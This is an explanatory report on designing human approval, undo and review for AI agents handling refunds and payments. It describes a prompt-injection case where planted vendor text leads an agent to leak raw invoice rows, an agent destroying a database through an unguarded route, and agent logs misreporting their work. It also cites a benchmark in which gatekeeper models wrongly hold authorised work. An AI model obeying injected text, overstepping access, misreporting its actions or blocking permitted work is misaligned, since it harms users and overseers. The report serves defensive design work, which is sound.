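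| | Catch rate 89% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented per payment | $4.45 | $0.68 |
| Cost of review per payment | about $2.20 | about $2.20 |
| Net result | gain of $2.25 | loss of $1.52 |
| Loss at which review breaks even | about $2,470 | about $16,200 |

The same approval gate on the same payments can make or lose money depending on the reviewer's catch rate. An organisation that has never measured that rate can't tell whether its gate is worth the money.

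Review is hard to justify for small refunds, even with the better reviewer. An $80 refund can lose at most about $80, so at an 89% catch rate, review saves money only if more than about 3% of such refunds are wrong. For $50 refunds, the figure is about 5%. The retailer's $50 threshold may therefore be too low, unless bad refunds are common or review costs much less than $2. But the retailer shouldn't raise the threshold on this arithmetic alone, because p can depend on the threshold. Customers who learn that nobody checks refunds under $200 may start to claim $199.

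False refusals can also make review cost more than it saves. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and settings as gatekeepers on 106 workplace decisions. The models allowed unsafe actions 1.0% of the time but wrongly held authorised work 28.1% of the time. In one scenario, an agent tries to send a single debt notice, and signed checks confirm that the notice is lawful and that the records support it. The notice resembles a notorious scheme for recovering welfare debts, and 24 of the 30 combinations held it. With r at 28.1%, the cost of review in the example rises to about $7.61 per payment, above the $4.45 it saves.

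That comparison is harsh because the benchmark includes, by design, cases that look dangerous but aren't. A hold also doesn't always lose the sale. If a manager releases the payment ten minutes later, v is the ten-minute delay plus a second review.

### Horvitz's three choices

The idea of weighing whether to act or ask is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar without asking.

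Horvitz gives each choice two values on a scale from 0 to 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they don't. The expected value of a choice is the average of its two values, weighted by the probability that the user wants the service. Take these invented values:

| | User wants it | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.5 |

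If there is a 50% chance that the user wants the action, doing nothing is worth 0.55, acting 0.75 and asking 0.80, so the program should ask. It should do nothing when the probability is below about 14%, act when it is above about 67%, and ask in between. The program must be surer before it acts without asking if an unwanted action would be harder to undo. For example, if this difficulty lowers the value of an unwanted action from 0.5 to 0, the threshold for acting rises from 67% to 87.5%.

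Designers can set the thresholds directly, as LookOut's users could, without calculating any of this. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies values like these, and the retailer's $50 cap is an example.

LookOut asked users what they wanted, which they could be expected to know, but a manager may not know whether a parcel is really lost. The approval rule therefore needs q and r, which Horvitz's account does not use.

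*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out what share of an agent's actions should go unreviewed. If a is that share, c_r the cost of a review and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

where β measures how far errors feed further errors. With β at zero, the best policy is to review everything if h is greater than c_r and nothing otherwise. This is the approval rule with a perfect reviewer. Once errors spread, a mixture can be best. In the book's illustration, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions alone, and at 0.8 of the review cost only 8%.

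The formula treats all actions as interchangeable, so it gives the share of actions to review but not which ones. The β term is still a useful correction to L, because a wrong delivery date that the agent later uses in ten refund decisions costs more than one wrong refund.

### Unknown odds, rare disasters and disagreement

The least reliable number in the rule is p. OpenAI's five serious errors in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, and they come from an early-2025 model running errands for consumers. A company's own records can improve the estimate, but only slowly. In the example with an 89% catch rate, review is no longer worthwhile once p falls below about 0.05%. To be 95% confident that p is that low, the company would need about 6,000 payments in a row without a harmful one, and it would have to be sure of noticing harm when it occurred.

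One way to handle uncertainty about p is to apply the rule with a low and a high estimate. If p could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, a $1 loss never justifies a $2 review, and a $1 million loss always does, even with the 13.6% catch rate. For the $5,000 payments, the benefit could be anywhere from $0.45 to $44.50, which may be less or more than the review costs, so the company needs better data before it relies on the answer.

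An average estimated from past payments can also miss rare, very large losses. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are harmful, and 99 of them lose $1,000 each while one loses $401,000. The average loss is still $5,000. But over its first 10,000 payments, the company has about a 90% chance of not seeing the large loss, and will probably estimate L at $1,000. At an 89% catch rate, review then seems to save only $0.89 for every $2.20 spent, so the company stops reviewing. It would do better to handle extreme losses separately, by having the payment provider refuse anything above a fixed amount or by requiring approval above that amount regardless of the average. Expected value is also the wrong basis for decisions about a loss that would close the company, because no savings on reviews could make up for it.

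People also disagree about which actions are risky. Pochampally had three computer science students label 156 short scenarios, choosing whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79. On the simpler question of whether to act, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.543, where 1 is perfect. Serdar and Mertayak's three raters agreed more, at 0.69 on a similar scale. Even so, when Serdar and Mertayak scored the models against the raters' majority instead of the labels they had assigned themselves, the share of authorised work wrongly held rose from 28.1% to 41.1%. Estimates of r and q therefore depend on who decides what counts as a mistake.

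It would be tempting to let the agent decide when to ask. Pochampally's results count against that. The scenarios included matched pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether a deleted file went to the trash or disappeared for good. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most of them, although that is close to the question of whether an effect leaves the organisation. (There were only 12 pairs for each feature, and about half of those on stakes and reversibility changed something else as well.)

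The models also asked much less often when they did the work themselves than when they judged a proposed action. One model asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and in 4.2% when doing the work. The two settings differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why the rates differed, but a model's answers to a questionnaire are clearly a poor predictor of how often it will stop and ask.

The three models that Pochampally tested did far better with explicit rules. They were right 97% to 100% of the time when a written policy settled each case. The retailer should therefore settle its disagreements once, in a meeting, and write down the result as amounts, named tools and conditions, so that software can enforce most of it.

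### When to ask during a long task

An agent may take thirty steps before it reaches the one that moves money, so designers must also decide when during a task it should ask for approval. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, reproduced Operator's instructions, which told it to confirm before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This timing helps safety because nothing has happened outside until the last step, and by then the user can see the complete order.

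Checking only at the end can waste a lot of work, though. If the agent misreads the request at step two, the user doesn't find out until step thirty. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. The participants repeatedly looked at the final result, searched the history from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

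The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling problem. Their program takes as input the chance that each step succeeds and the time needed to confirm a result, inspect a step and redo it. It then calculates the expected time for each possible next checkpoint. If there is no error, the user needs only the time to confirm. If there is one, the program adds the time to find it, repeat steps and finish the remaining work, weighted by the probability that the first error occurred at each step. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest total expected time.

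They then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents shopping online, editing images and playing a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

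These savings apply to unreliable agents. The simulated agents succeeded at each step 87.5% to 93% of the time, so about two runs in three would contain an error, and the researchers planted an error in six of each participant's seven trials. If agents succeeded at each step 99.5% of the time, they would complete a 12-step task 94% of the time, and most intermediate checks would interrupt the task without catching an error.

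The model also measures only time, so a permanently deleted file counts as no worse than the seconds needed to redo the step. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. A schedule of this kind can therefore be used with an approval gate but can't replace one.

*A2H* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent contacts a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, when an action has irreversible side effects, or when it is stuck in a loop or out of steps. The confidence trigger misses mistakes the agent is confident about. The trigger for irreversible actions doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, because developers flag those actions in advance.

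Suppose the retailer's agent has 300 complaints to work through after a fire at a courier's warehouse. A manager could check its first ten proposed refunds, where a misread policy would show up, and correct the agent before it prepares the other 290. Refunds above $50 would still need approval immediately before payment.

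## Use staging, delay and undo in place of prior approval

The retailer can let the agent finish without prior approval, then either hold back the effect of its work or allow it and keep a way to reverse it. A person then reviews results instead of proposals, and can review many together.

### Holding an effect back, or reversing it

Staging means preparing a change somewhere it has no effect yet. The simplest case is a draft, such as an apology the agent writes but does not send. In a dry run, software shows what an action would do without doing it, for example by listing the 40 orders it would cancel. An agent can also edit a copy of the data, or a branch, which is a separate version of a program's code. Programmers merge a branch into the main version through a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review.

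A pull request protects the code only if somebody reads it properly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review agent-written code and found that they approved more as they gained experience, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a fintech startup who had agents read each change and then checked the agents' findings, but the platform recorded only an approval.

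Delay suits actions that are ready to carry out. A mail system can hold each message for ten minutes, and the retailer's overnight hold does the same for refunds. Soft deletion hides a record but keeps it recoverable for a set time.

If the effect has already happened, the retailer needs either a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the earlier state, or a compensating transaction, which is a new action that offsets the old one. For example, the retailer might charge a customer again after a mistaken refund. This corrects the accounts, but the customer still sees two unexplained entries and may dispute the new charge.

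### One staged change, from edit to commit

Zhong and colleagues, who analysed the reports of agents damaging files, also built a Linux filesystem called YoloFS to address the problem. It shows what each command changed, lets the agent or the user undo the changes, and asks the user before a command reads a sensitive file. In one of their tests, a user asks a coding agent to run a project's formatter, which should only tidy the layout of code but also deletes documentation.

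1. The agent runs the script. YoloFS doesn't ask for approval, because the script only touches files inside the project.
2. When the script opens a source file to change it, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and sends the changes to the copy. When the script deletes a document, YoloFS hides the document from the agent but leaves the real file alone. A journal records both changes.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changes for the agent: two source files rewritten, two documents deleted.
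4. The agent inspects the changes, goes back to the state before the command, reads the script and concludes that it isn't a real formatter.
5. At the end of the session, the user sees the net changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. Only a commit alters the real files, and the agent can't make one.

The researchers set 11 tasks of this kind, each with hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, once because it thought deleting the source folder was a normal part of deployment. Those changes stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them. The study didn't test whether a user would have noticed the damage, because an automated program stood in for the user throughout.

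On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate. Most of the remaining interruptions concerned files outside the project. YoloFS has to ask before the agent reads a password file, because a read can't be undone.

### Where the undo comes from

The case for checking results instead of proposals goes back at least to *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a program for running actions that language models generate. The paper argues that people find it easier to judge what an action did than to read the code beforehand. Checking afterward is safe only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is small. When an action can't be undone, the program therefore limits the agent's access, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

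GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. With versioning, the database keeps the change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the user can undo the change before committing it, but it slows the database and can make other users wait. With reversal, the change takes effect at once and a model writes a second command to cancel it. GoEx can test the pair of commands on a small mock database first, but the model also writes that database.

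For calls to web services, GoEx records which reversals worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. One error may be tolerable for a chat message, but a single failed reversal of a large payment could lose the full amount. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that some work, such as an audit report, can't be judged by the result alone and needs a check of the process.

Later evidence favours restoring a saved copy over writing an undo afterwards. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), restoring a saved copy of an agent's old instructions brought back its old behaviour, but an undo written by a model that could not see those instructions did not. The experiment tried only three such undos, all close rewrites of one another, but there is reason to expect the same elsewhere because, as *CoAgent* (2026) points out, a destructive command often destroys the information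 needed to reverse it. CoAgent's tools therefore save that information before they act. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies its structure and rows.

The retailer's software should also treat any tool with no known undo as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's calls and runs a matching reversal for each one after a failure. If the system can't find a reversal, it instead treats the call as having had no side effects, which is wrong for a sent email.

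### Transactions for a whole task

Databases have long used transactions, groups of changes that all take effect or all fail. *POLAR* (2026) traces much of the recent work on agents to the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 for jobs too long to hold open as one transaction. Each step of a saga has a compensating step, and if the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

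A saga can't reverse a sent email, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether software can delay or reverse them. In the paper's example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and notifies the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

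The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, because the task failed or changed before it finished. With compensation alone, 400 of them were sent. Atomix sent none, and it still delivered all 500 legitimate emails in a parallel test. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 were sent, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. The protection is also incomplete when a task ends in two irreversible actions, because the first may succeed and the second fail.

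*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the waiting period to check the task as a whole. An agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a password, summarise them and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak the password. Cordon keeps local changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and releases them only after checking how each result led to the next. In a test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed those workflows around the violations that Cordon looks for, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

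The same study shows why a version-control tool is a poor way to take snapshots. After a failed step, restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences from the original state, because Git does not restore untracked files. The agent could not resume its task in any of 15 trials.

Transactions also need a rule for lost replies. If the payment provider issues a refund but its confirmation never arrives, an agent that retries will issue it twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) has the software look up what happened before it retries.

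### What undo cannot reach

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund in the overnight queue can meet all three, but only if the email promising the refund is held too. Undo doesn't work once a customer's address has gone to the wrong person, or once a colleague has read a message and acted on it, because deleting the message doesn't erase what the reader learned.

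Recovering a settled payment takes someone else's cooperation, and cancelling a payment that is still on its way may not stop it. *ActWithin* (2026) describes a cheque-issuing service where the payee can still deposit a cancelled cheque unless the bank separately stops it. It also cites an audit of the City University of New York, which had issued a payment twice. Somebody cashed the original before the stop was in place, and the university never recovered the $544.

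Effects in systems the organisation doesn't own, such as the courier's bill, raise the same difficulty. Users may mistake a partial undo for a full one, so *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects it can't reverse. Even when a reversal is possible, it may cost too much. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) argues for a recovery budget, using the example of a shopping agent whose wrong order is expensive to return.

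The number of approvals that undo can replace therefore depends on the type of work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs from two agent benchmarks, including customer-service tasks, and counted the points at which their rules would have required approval. Letting the agent proceed when a private file could be restored from a saved copy reduced the count only from 1,904 to 1,903. YoloFS avoided far more approvals because its tasks consisted entirely of work on files. Most of the refund agent's actions affect customers and payment systems, so delay should help the retailer more than snapshots would.

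### An undo window closes

A reversible action can later become irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had a second writer change a different paragraph. Restoring an earlier snapshot removed both the agent's mistake and the second writer's work. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit preserved the later work, but when the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, a person had to decide how to resolve the conflict.

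At the retailer, correcting a shipment wrongly marked as lost prevents the refunds only until the overnight job runs.

An undo window therefore helps only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel < length of the window

Suppose the hold on refunds ends at 6 am and the accounts team goes home at 6 pm. A refund queued at 5:30 pm is held for twelve and a half hours, but the team is there to catch a mistake for only the first half hour. If most wrong refunds are discovered when a customer complains a week later, even a hold until noon will miss them. The retailer can measure how long errors take to be noticed by placing a few deliberately wrong refunds in the queue and seeing who finds them and when.

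Someone also has to be responsible for each held action during the delay. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) gives each held payment a responsible role, a deputy, a review deadline and an escalation before the cutoff. If time runs out, the case goes to someone else and the payment stays on hold. The retailer's hold instead releases the payment if nobody objects, which is reasonable for $30 but not for $3,000. The deadline for cancelling should also fall before the hold expires, because cancelling takes time. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) builds a margin like this into ticket sales.

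A delay window can cover one route to an effect and miss another. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the PocketOS database, already delayed some deletions by 48 hours. But according to Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, the agent used an older route that deleted the database immediately and made its backups look unavailable. The company kept separate off-site copies for disasters, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway restored the data and extended the 48-hour delay. Another Railway customer later erased data with a command inside the database, asked for the same recovery, and was told in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that these were "two very different scenarios".

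Waiting can also reveal facts that no reviewer could have known earlier. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed show conflicting information for minutes at a time. A program that waited to ship or refund until it had confirmed the payment's final status handled 85.4% of cases correctly, against 65.7% for one that shipped at the first sign of payment. The program that waited still lost about $245 per case when confirmation came after the delivery deadline.

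### Approve first, review the batch, or sample afterwards

Suppose the refund agent proposes 200 refunds a day, averaging $80 each, and four of them are wrong. Each review takes three minutes, and the reviewer recognises every wrong refund they open (a generous assumption).

| | Approve each refund first | Review the day's batch during the hold | Check a random 10% after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
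| Delay for the customer | Until a reviewer reaches the refund | None beyond the hold | None |
| Money lost to wrong refunds | None | None if the review finishes in time, otherwise up to $320 | About $320 a day |
| Reviewer effort | 10 hours | Up to 10 hours | 1 hour |

At $40 an hour, reading all 200 refunds costs $400 to save $320, whether the reviewer does it before or during the hold. But with a batch, a manager can sort the list by customer or reason and, without reading every refund, see that 30 of them rest on the same misread sentence of the policy. That would be hard to spot in 30 separate requests. The manager can then hold those 30 and release the rest.

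The manager can also check one fact about every refund rather than checking a few refunds in full. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewing drafts with nine lines of figures caught 32% of the faulty ones with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped most, although the test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and people may check differently. Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewing outputs alone misses some errors, however careful the reviewer, so the one fact should come from outside the agent's summary, such as from the courier's record.

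Sampling after payment recovers little money directly, because on an ordinary day a sample of 20 has only about a one-in-three chance of including a wrong refund. It is much better at detecting a fault in the agent. If a change to the agent raises the number of wrong refunds from four to 40, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one, and will contain four on average. By then the retailer has paid out $3,200, so sampling suits small refunds with a daily limit but would be reckless for bank transfers.

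Reviewers find more errors by choosing what to check than by checking at random. *EviSearch* (2026) used two agents to extract data from reports of clinical trials and sent people the items on which the agents appeared to disagree, which were 15.6% of the total. Reviewing those items raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same share at random raised it to 93.0%. American states also have to choose which food benefit cases to check before payment, because they rarely have enough staff to check them all. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates choosing cases by their estimated risk or by specific errors that an AI tool flags.

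The retailer could start by checking refunds where the courier's record contradicts the customer. It should still choose part of the sample at random, because checking only suspicious refunds can't show how many ordinary-looking ones are wrong.

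## Show the approver what the action will do, and run only what was approved

Some actions still have to wait for a person's approval because the organisation can't hold them back or undo them, and a mistake would be unacceptable. The quality of that person's decision depends heavily on what the approval screen shows.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the usual approval screen shows too little. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is a permitted recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only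 this request has no reason to refuse it. But sending the file would break the user's restriction, because it contains the raw invoice rows the agent copied several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. An approver can miss it even after studying the request closely. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself, so a screen that highlights the recipient may be enough.

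### What the approver needs

To judge a pending action, an approver needs the original instruction, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and evidence independent of the agent's account.

Suppose the retailer's agent sent a customer a replacement for a lost coat on Monday. On Wednesday the customer writes again, and the agent asks to refund the $80. Many approval prompts would show the manager "Refund $80, parcel lost", which is accurate. A better screen would show this:

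| What the manager needs | What the screen shows | Where the program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | "Refund or replace a lost item, never both" | The retailer's policy, word for word |
| The exact action | $80 to the card that paid for the order, with the order number | The pending tool call |
| The combined effect | The customer would have a new coat and the money | The program's record of earlier calls |
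| Independent evidence | The last scan of the parcel, at a depot | The courier's record |

None of this information comes from the agent's description of its work, which can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

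### How the consent ledger gets its facts

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that meets all four needs. A recorder outside the agent logs each call the agent makes, with its arguments and effects. Another program tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth, the tracker treats the fourth as a descendant of all three, even if the agent copied from only one. The tracker can therefore list sources that a file doesn't draw on, but it doesn't silently drop a sensitive one.

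In the auditor case, the record has to include what each operation did, such as selecting rows or adding them up, as well as where the data came from. A proper file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the source alone doesn't distinguish it from a file that contains those rows. Here, one entry shows that the agent selected raw rows, and the ledger links that entry to the pending message.

The approver sees the user's restriction at the top, in its original words, followed by the file's history and the exact transfer. Directly above the buttons, the screen shows one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction. The approver can open the record entries that support the statement. If the record has gaps, the software reports the result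 as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

The ledger requires less work from users than some other ways of tracking data, because the user writes one restriction and the software does the tracking. Researchers have proposed that users label data by how much they trust it. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products they surveyed offers this, which they attribute partly to a mismatch with how people think about their data.

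### Four screens and 960 decisions

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and had up to 12 steps.

The conventional prompt briefly described the action. A second screen added the exact arguments of the tool call. A third also showed the original restriction and a full chronological log of events. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the pending action.

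| | Conventional prompt | With exact arguments | With full log | Consent ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

People who saw the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though the study was about approving and denying requests. Giving people more information accounted for nearly three quarters of the ledger's improvement over the conventional prompt. An organisation that can't build a ledger could therefore get much of the benefit by showing approvers the arguments, the restriction and the log.

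The advantage of the ledger over the full log is less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for task type, task length and trial order, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowers the approval rate for unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. Each screen had only 20 users, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The evidence that the ledger is faster than the log is a little stronger. It saves an estimated 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

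The ledger showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how restricted data passed through several files, and suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The better screens also made people refuse more legitimate work, which matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the study. Over 100,000 requests, reviewers using the ledger would stop about 31 more harmful actions than those using the conventional prompt, and wrongly refuse about 5,800 more harmless ones. At the invented costs from the payment example ($5,000 for a harmful payment, $20 for a wrong refusal and $40 an hour for the reviewer), the ledger would prevent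 an extra $154,000 of losses and add about $135,000 in costs, a net gain of about $19,000. The rates would probably change too, because people who hardly ever see a harmful request may start to approve everything.

### When the ledger itself is wrong

The volunteers saw correct statements about consequences. In real use, software has to work out the consequences, and Hossain and colleagues tested this separately. Their monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. It flagged a smaller share of cumulative violations (69 of 80) than of local ones (38 of 40).

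When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's own restriction, the monitor caught only 30 of the 80 cumulative violations, and its false alarms tripled to 15. A general warning that an action involves sensitive data is a poor substitute for the user's specific restriction, such as "summary totals only".

The monitor can also block actions without asking anybody. In 120 runs with planted text, an agent built on a small open model carried out 52 unauthorised actions when the software approved everything, and six when it blocked alerts and unknowns. With blocking, the agent finished four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. With another small model, unauthorised actions fell from 58 to seven. But when part of the event record was missing, blocking every unknown cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person, noting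 what evidence is missing. A retailer with an incomplete record would need to do something like this, or its agent would often stop for no good reason.

A missed violation leaves no sign of a problem on the screen, so it is worse for the approver than a false alarm. The study didn't test whether people notice a wrong or incomplete statement, which the researchers call a necessary next experiment.

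### Faster checking and false confidence

Evidence from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that people may not notice. After their first observations, the researchers redesigned the browser agent's display. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology company then used the old and new displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

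When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. Their figures imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. But when people missed one, they rated their confidence higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain, including the time saved.

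One likely cause is that the researchers based the check marks on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. The ledger takes its facts from an independent recorder and shows no verdict. People's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log, although the two studies used different tasks and can't be compared directly.

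Showing the agent's process more neatly didn't help either. In an earlier round with 12 other people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with citations, and a list of requirements. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A manager could likewise approve a refund to the wrong customer because the screen correctly shows that the agent read the complaint, looked up the order and consulted the policy.

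An approver's confidence is a poor guide to when to look harder. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often expressed high confidence after missing a defect with no outward sign, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct this. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the screen has to flag a conflict (such as a courier's record showing that the parcel arrived) each time one occurs, because the approver may not look for it.

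### Three approvers and one misleading screen

Adding approvers helps little if they all rely on the same misleading screen. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on a $7.8 million interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), it instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which wasn't due until 2023.

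Three people had passed the payment, one more than the usual maker and checker. According to the trial court's February 2021 ruling, staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and meant to divert the principal to an internal account. This required filling in three fields, but all three people believed the principal field alone was enough. A pop-up warned that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much.

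The three checks were not independent, because the approvers shared a wrong belief about the fields and nothing on the screen contradicted it. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have passed the payment too. The approvers needed to see that about $894 million would leave the bank, when only $7.8 million of interest was due. A person could have spotted that discrepancy without understanding the fields. Software could also have compared the two amounts and refused the payment.

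Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million, and the trial court let them keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, two years after Citibank's mistaken payment. It called the result a "huge windfall" and found that the lenders had been on notice of the mistake.

The retailer can make a second approval more independent by giving the second approver different information. A manager might see the proposed refund and the policy, while someone in accounts sees only the courier's record and the total already paid to that customer.

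### Tie the approval to one exact action

Even a careful approval is useless if the software then runs a different action. Suppose a manager approves an $80 refund. Before the payment goes out, the agent rereads the order, adds the delivery charge and a second item, and changes the call to $180. If the program stored only that the manager approved "the refund", it may send $180.

Binding prevents this by attaching the approval to the particular call the manager saw. A common way to do it uses a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different code. The retailer's software could work like this:

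1. The program fixes the details of the pending call, including the tool, order number, amount and recipient, and calculates a hash of them.
2. The screen shows the manager those same details.
3. When the manager approves, the program stores the hash with the manager's name, an expiry time and a number that allows the approval to be used once.
4. Just before paying, the payment code calculates the hash of the call it is about to send. It pays only if the two hashes match, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it.
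5. If anything has changed, the payment code refuses, and the manager receives a new request that highlights the difference.

The payment code has to check that each payment matches what was approved, and the agent must not be able to create or edit approval records. Otherwise, the restriction works only if the agent follows it.

The hash has to cover the contents of any file the action uses. In the auditor case, a hash of the name "report.csv" would still match if the agent replaced the file's contents after the approval. Likewise, a hash of a command that runs a script would still match if somebody edited the script.

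Some effects depend on data outside the call. A call that marks a shipment as lost, for example, contains only the shipment number. If the shipment held 300 parcels when a manager approved the call and holds 340 when it runs, the overnight job will pay out $27,200 instead of $24,000. The program should therefore store the number of parcels with the approval and ask again if that number has changed.

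An expiry time on the approval protects against changes that the program doesn't track. The courier may find the parcel an hour after the manager approves the refund, or the customer may withdraw the complaint. Ten minutes may be long enough for a refund that should go out at once. If the retailer holds refunds overnight, the approval has to last until the hold ends, and the program should check the courier's record again before it pays.

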